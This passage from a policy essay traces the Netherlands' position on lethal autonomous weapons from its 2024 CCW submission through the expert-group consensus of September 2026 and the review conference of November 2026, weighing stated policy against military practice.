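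Within this broad class, the government distinguishes weapons that can change their own task, goal or rules of engagement without human approval. It regards them as inherently unpredictable and outside a responsible chain of command. It says they "could potentially" be subject to a future prohibition, a rather cautious position given that it had accepted a ban in full two years earlier. These weapons are the submission's closest equivalent to the fully autonomous weapons of the earlier documents, a term the government did not use in the submission.

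### What the Netherlands would ban

Later in the submission the government is firmer. It wants a legally binding instrument, preferably a new protocol to the CCW, that explicitly bans autonomous weapons that nobody can design, develop or use in accordance with international law. It suggests three categories:

- weapons designed to attack civilians or civilian objects;
- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering;
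- weapons designed in such a way that a person cannot reasonably predict and control their effects in the circumstances of use.

The first two mostly restate existing law. The third is the most important and could include weapons that change their own task. It also goes further than the 2022 joint paper, because a weapon can be under a commander's orders and still have effects the commander cannot predict.

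Harpy probably remains legal. It cannot change its task, and its users can predict what it will do over an empty stretch of sea. But they cannot call it back, and a critic could argue that someone who can only predict the effects does not "control" them. The councils would have answered in 2015 that choosing the area, the time and the target type is enough control. The Dutch government did not say whether it still agrees.

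The category also mixes two tests. The word "designed" concerns the weapon itself, but "the circumstances of their use" concerns how a commander uses it. The same munition may have predictable effects over the open sea and unpredictable ones along a busy coast. A reviewer would then have to decide whether to reject the weapon entirely or only prohibit its use along such coasts. The Dutch practice of approving weapons under conditions suggests the reviewer would only restrict its use.

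For the weapons that stay legal, the government lists measures such as limits on the types and number of targets, limits on time and area, an intuitive interface, testing, legal reviews and training. It also says that people should maintain "situational awareness" over the area in which the weapon operates. Read strictly, this goes beyond the 2015 account, in which commanders exercised much of their control before launch. If a weapon searched for four hours, somebody would have to keep watching. But the government presents these as measures that states *could* take, and adds that no single set suits every weapon.

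The government mentioned only the ordinary rules of state and individual responsibility when it discussed liability, so the Dutch proposal did not include the councils' idea of strict state responsibility.

### Language in 2025

The government took up the broader subject of military AI in February 2023, when it hosted the summit on responsible military AI that the ministers had announced in their letter to parliament. It also submitted a General Assembly resolution on military AI with South Korea, which states adopted in 2024. In April 2025 the Kingdom of the Netherlands (2025) set out its views on the subject. Its main requirement was that states apply AI in accordance with international law.

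At the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, In den Bosch recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities". He said in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* that states need clear and "technology-agnostic" measures where existing law does not suffice. He did not mention meaningful human control, or human judgment and control. He stressed military need much more than the ministers did in 2016, when they told parliament that the lawful uses of autonomous weapons were very limited. But one short speech does not prove a change of policy, and the Netherlands had a reason to avoid disputed terms because it was by then chairing the talks.

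In den Bosch regretted in the same speech that several European countries had withdrawn from the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, while acknowledging why they felt compelled to do so. States had given up these weapons in peacetime, and some wanted them back when they felt threatened. States might likewise withdraw from a treaty on autonomous weapons, so a treaty may not settle the matter.

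### The Dutch chair and the agreed text of September 2026

In den Bosch chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. The group's mandate was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could become a treaty, a political declaration or something else. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he said that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that states preferred to finish before the end of 2025, but they needed the whole period.

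In den Bosch worked with a "rolling text", a draft he compiled from states' proposals in 2024 and revised after each round. In January 2026, he took observers such as civil society groups through his latest changes, Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. A cross-regional group of states has also called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. In March, In den Bosch told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026).

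The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The Netherlands welcomed it as a breakthrough, though The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) notes that the report is not binding.

In den Bosch described the contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The agreed elements include a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, and a requirement of human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law. They also include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

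The last requirement is close to the councils' 2015 request that people be able to anticipate a weapon's behaviour. The list of subjects also resembles the Dutch submission of 2024. These similarities are weak evidence of Dutch influence on the substance, because the chair built his text from many states' proposals and many states had raised the same subjects. The clearest Dutch contribution is the chairing.

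States reached consensus by weakening the text. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. PAX had already complained in 2016 that the Dutch position relied too much on trusting other states.

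### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group asked the CCW's review conference to endorse the elements and decide how to continue. Before the conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, Travers (2026) wondered in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to launch negotiations.

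On Saturday 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular for the weak wording. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that it could also be viewed negatively. In the Dutch press, Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026) reported it more favourably, as an agreement by 128 countries to work on international rules for two years.

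The Netherlands was not one of the seven, although in 2024 it had asked for a legally binding instrument. This may be because it had long chaired the expert group and a chair is supposed to stay neutral, but the group had finished its work by then. Loyalty to NATO is a less likely explanation, because Belgium, one of the seven, is also a member.

In the 2022 letter, the ministers argued for staying in the CCW, where every country can block a decision, because a treaty without the major military powers would probably not be effective. Four years later, Russia and China had accepted a common text, which they would hardly have done in a forum they had not joined. But the explicit ban that the Netherlands has officially pursued since 2022 does not exist, and the earliest realistic date for it has moved to 2028. Whether staying was right depends on what happens in the next two years. If they end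 with another text that leaves control to each state, the countries that want a treaty would lose little by writing one elsewhere.

### Stated policy and practice

These letters, papers and speeches contain much more about what ministers and diplomats want than about what the Dutch forces do. In 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren called partially autonomous weapons indispensable to a modern army and expected defence against such weapons to require far-reaching automation. The documents show that the Netherlands intends to have these weapons, but not which ones or under what conditions.

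The government says that its weapons record data, that its committee reviews the weapons and publishes its advice where secrecy allows, and that the Defence Academy was working on a way to verify and accredit autonomous systems. It also says that the Ministry of Defence was drafting additional internal policies on autonomous weapons in April 2024. Most of this information concerns procedures rather than results.

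Suppose the ministry buys a loitering munition that shows its operator a target and waits for approval. The manufacturer will advertise this as human control, but under the Dutch characterisation of 2024 the munition is still an autonomous weapon if the approval is merely nominal. To determine whether it is, an investigator would need evidence that the manufacturer's brochure does not provide, namely how long operators take, what they see and how often they refuse.

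The data recorder could supply this, provided it stores the operator's screen and answers as well as the munition's route. The ministers' remark in 2021 that systems differ in what they record is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. During the debate on Belhaj's memorandum, Van Ginneken of D66 called that reply rather short and wanted a uniform data trail so that investigators could establish, for instance, whether someone had hacked a weapon. Policy would also have to become specific in the committee's advice on a particular weapon and in the letter to parliament about its purchase.

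The ministers promised to request the update that the councils had recommended "bij een volgend sleutelmoment" (at a future key moment). The AIV's work programme for 2026–2028 lists autonomous weapons only among possible subjects, which suggests that the AIV had not started on a third report when it drew up the programme. The decision of November 2026 would be a natural occasion to request one. Last time, the government asked for advice about seventeen months before a review conference, which proved too late.
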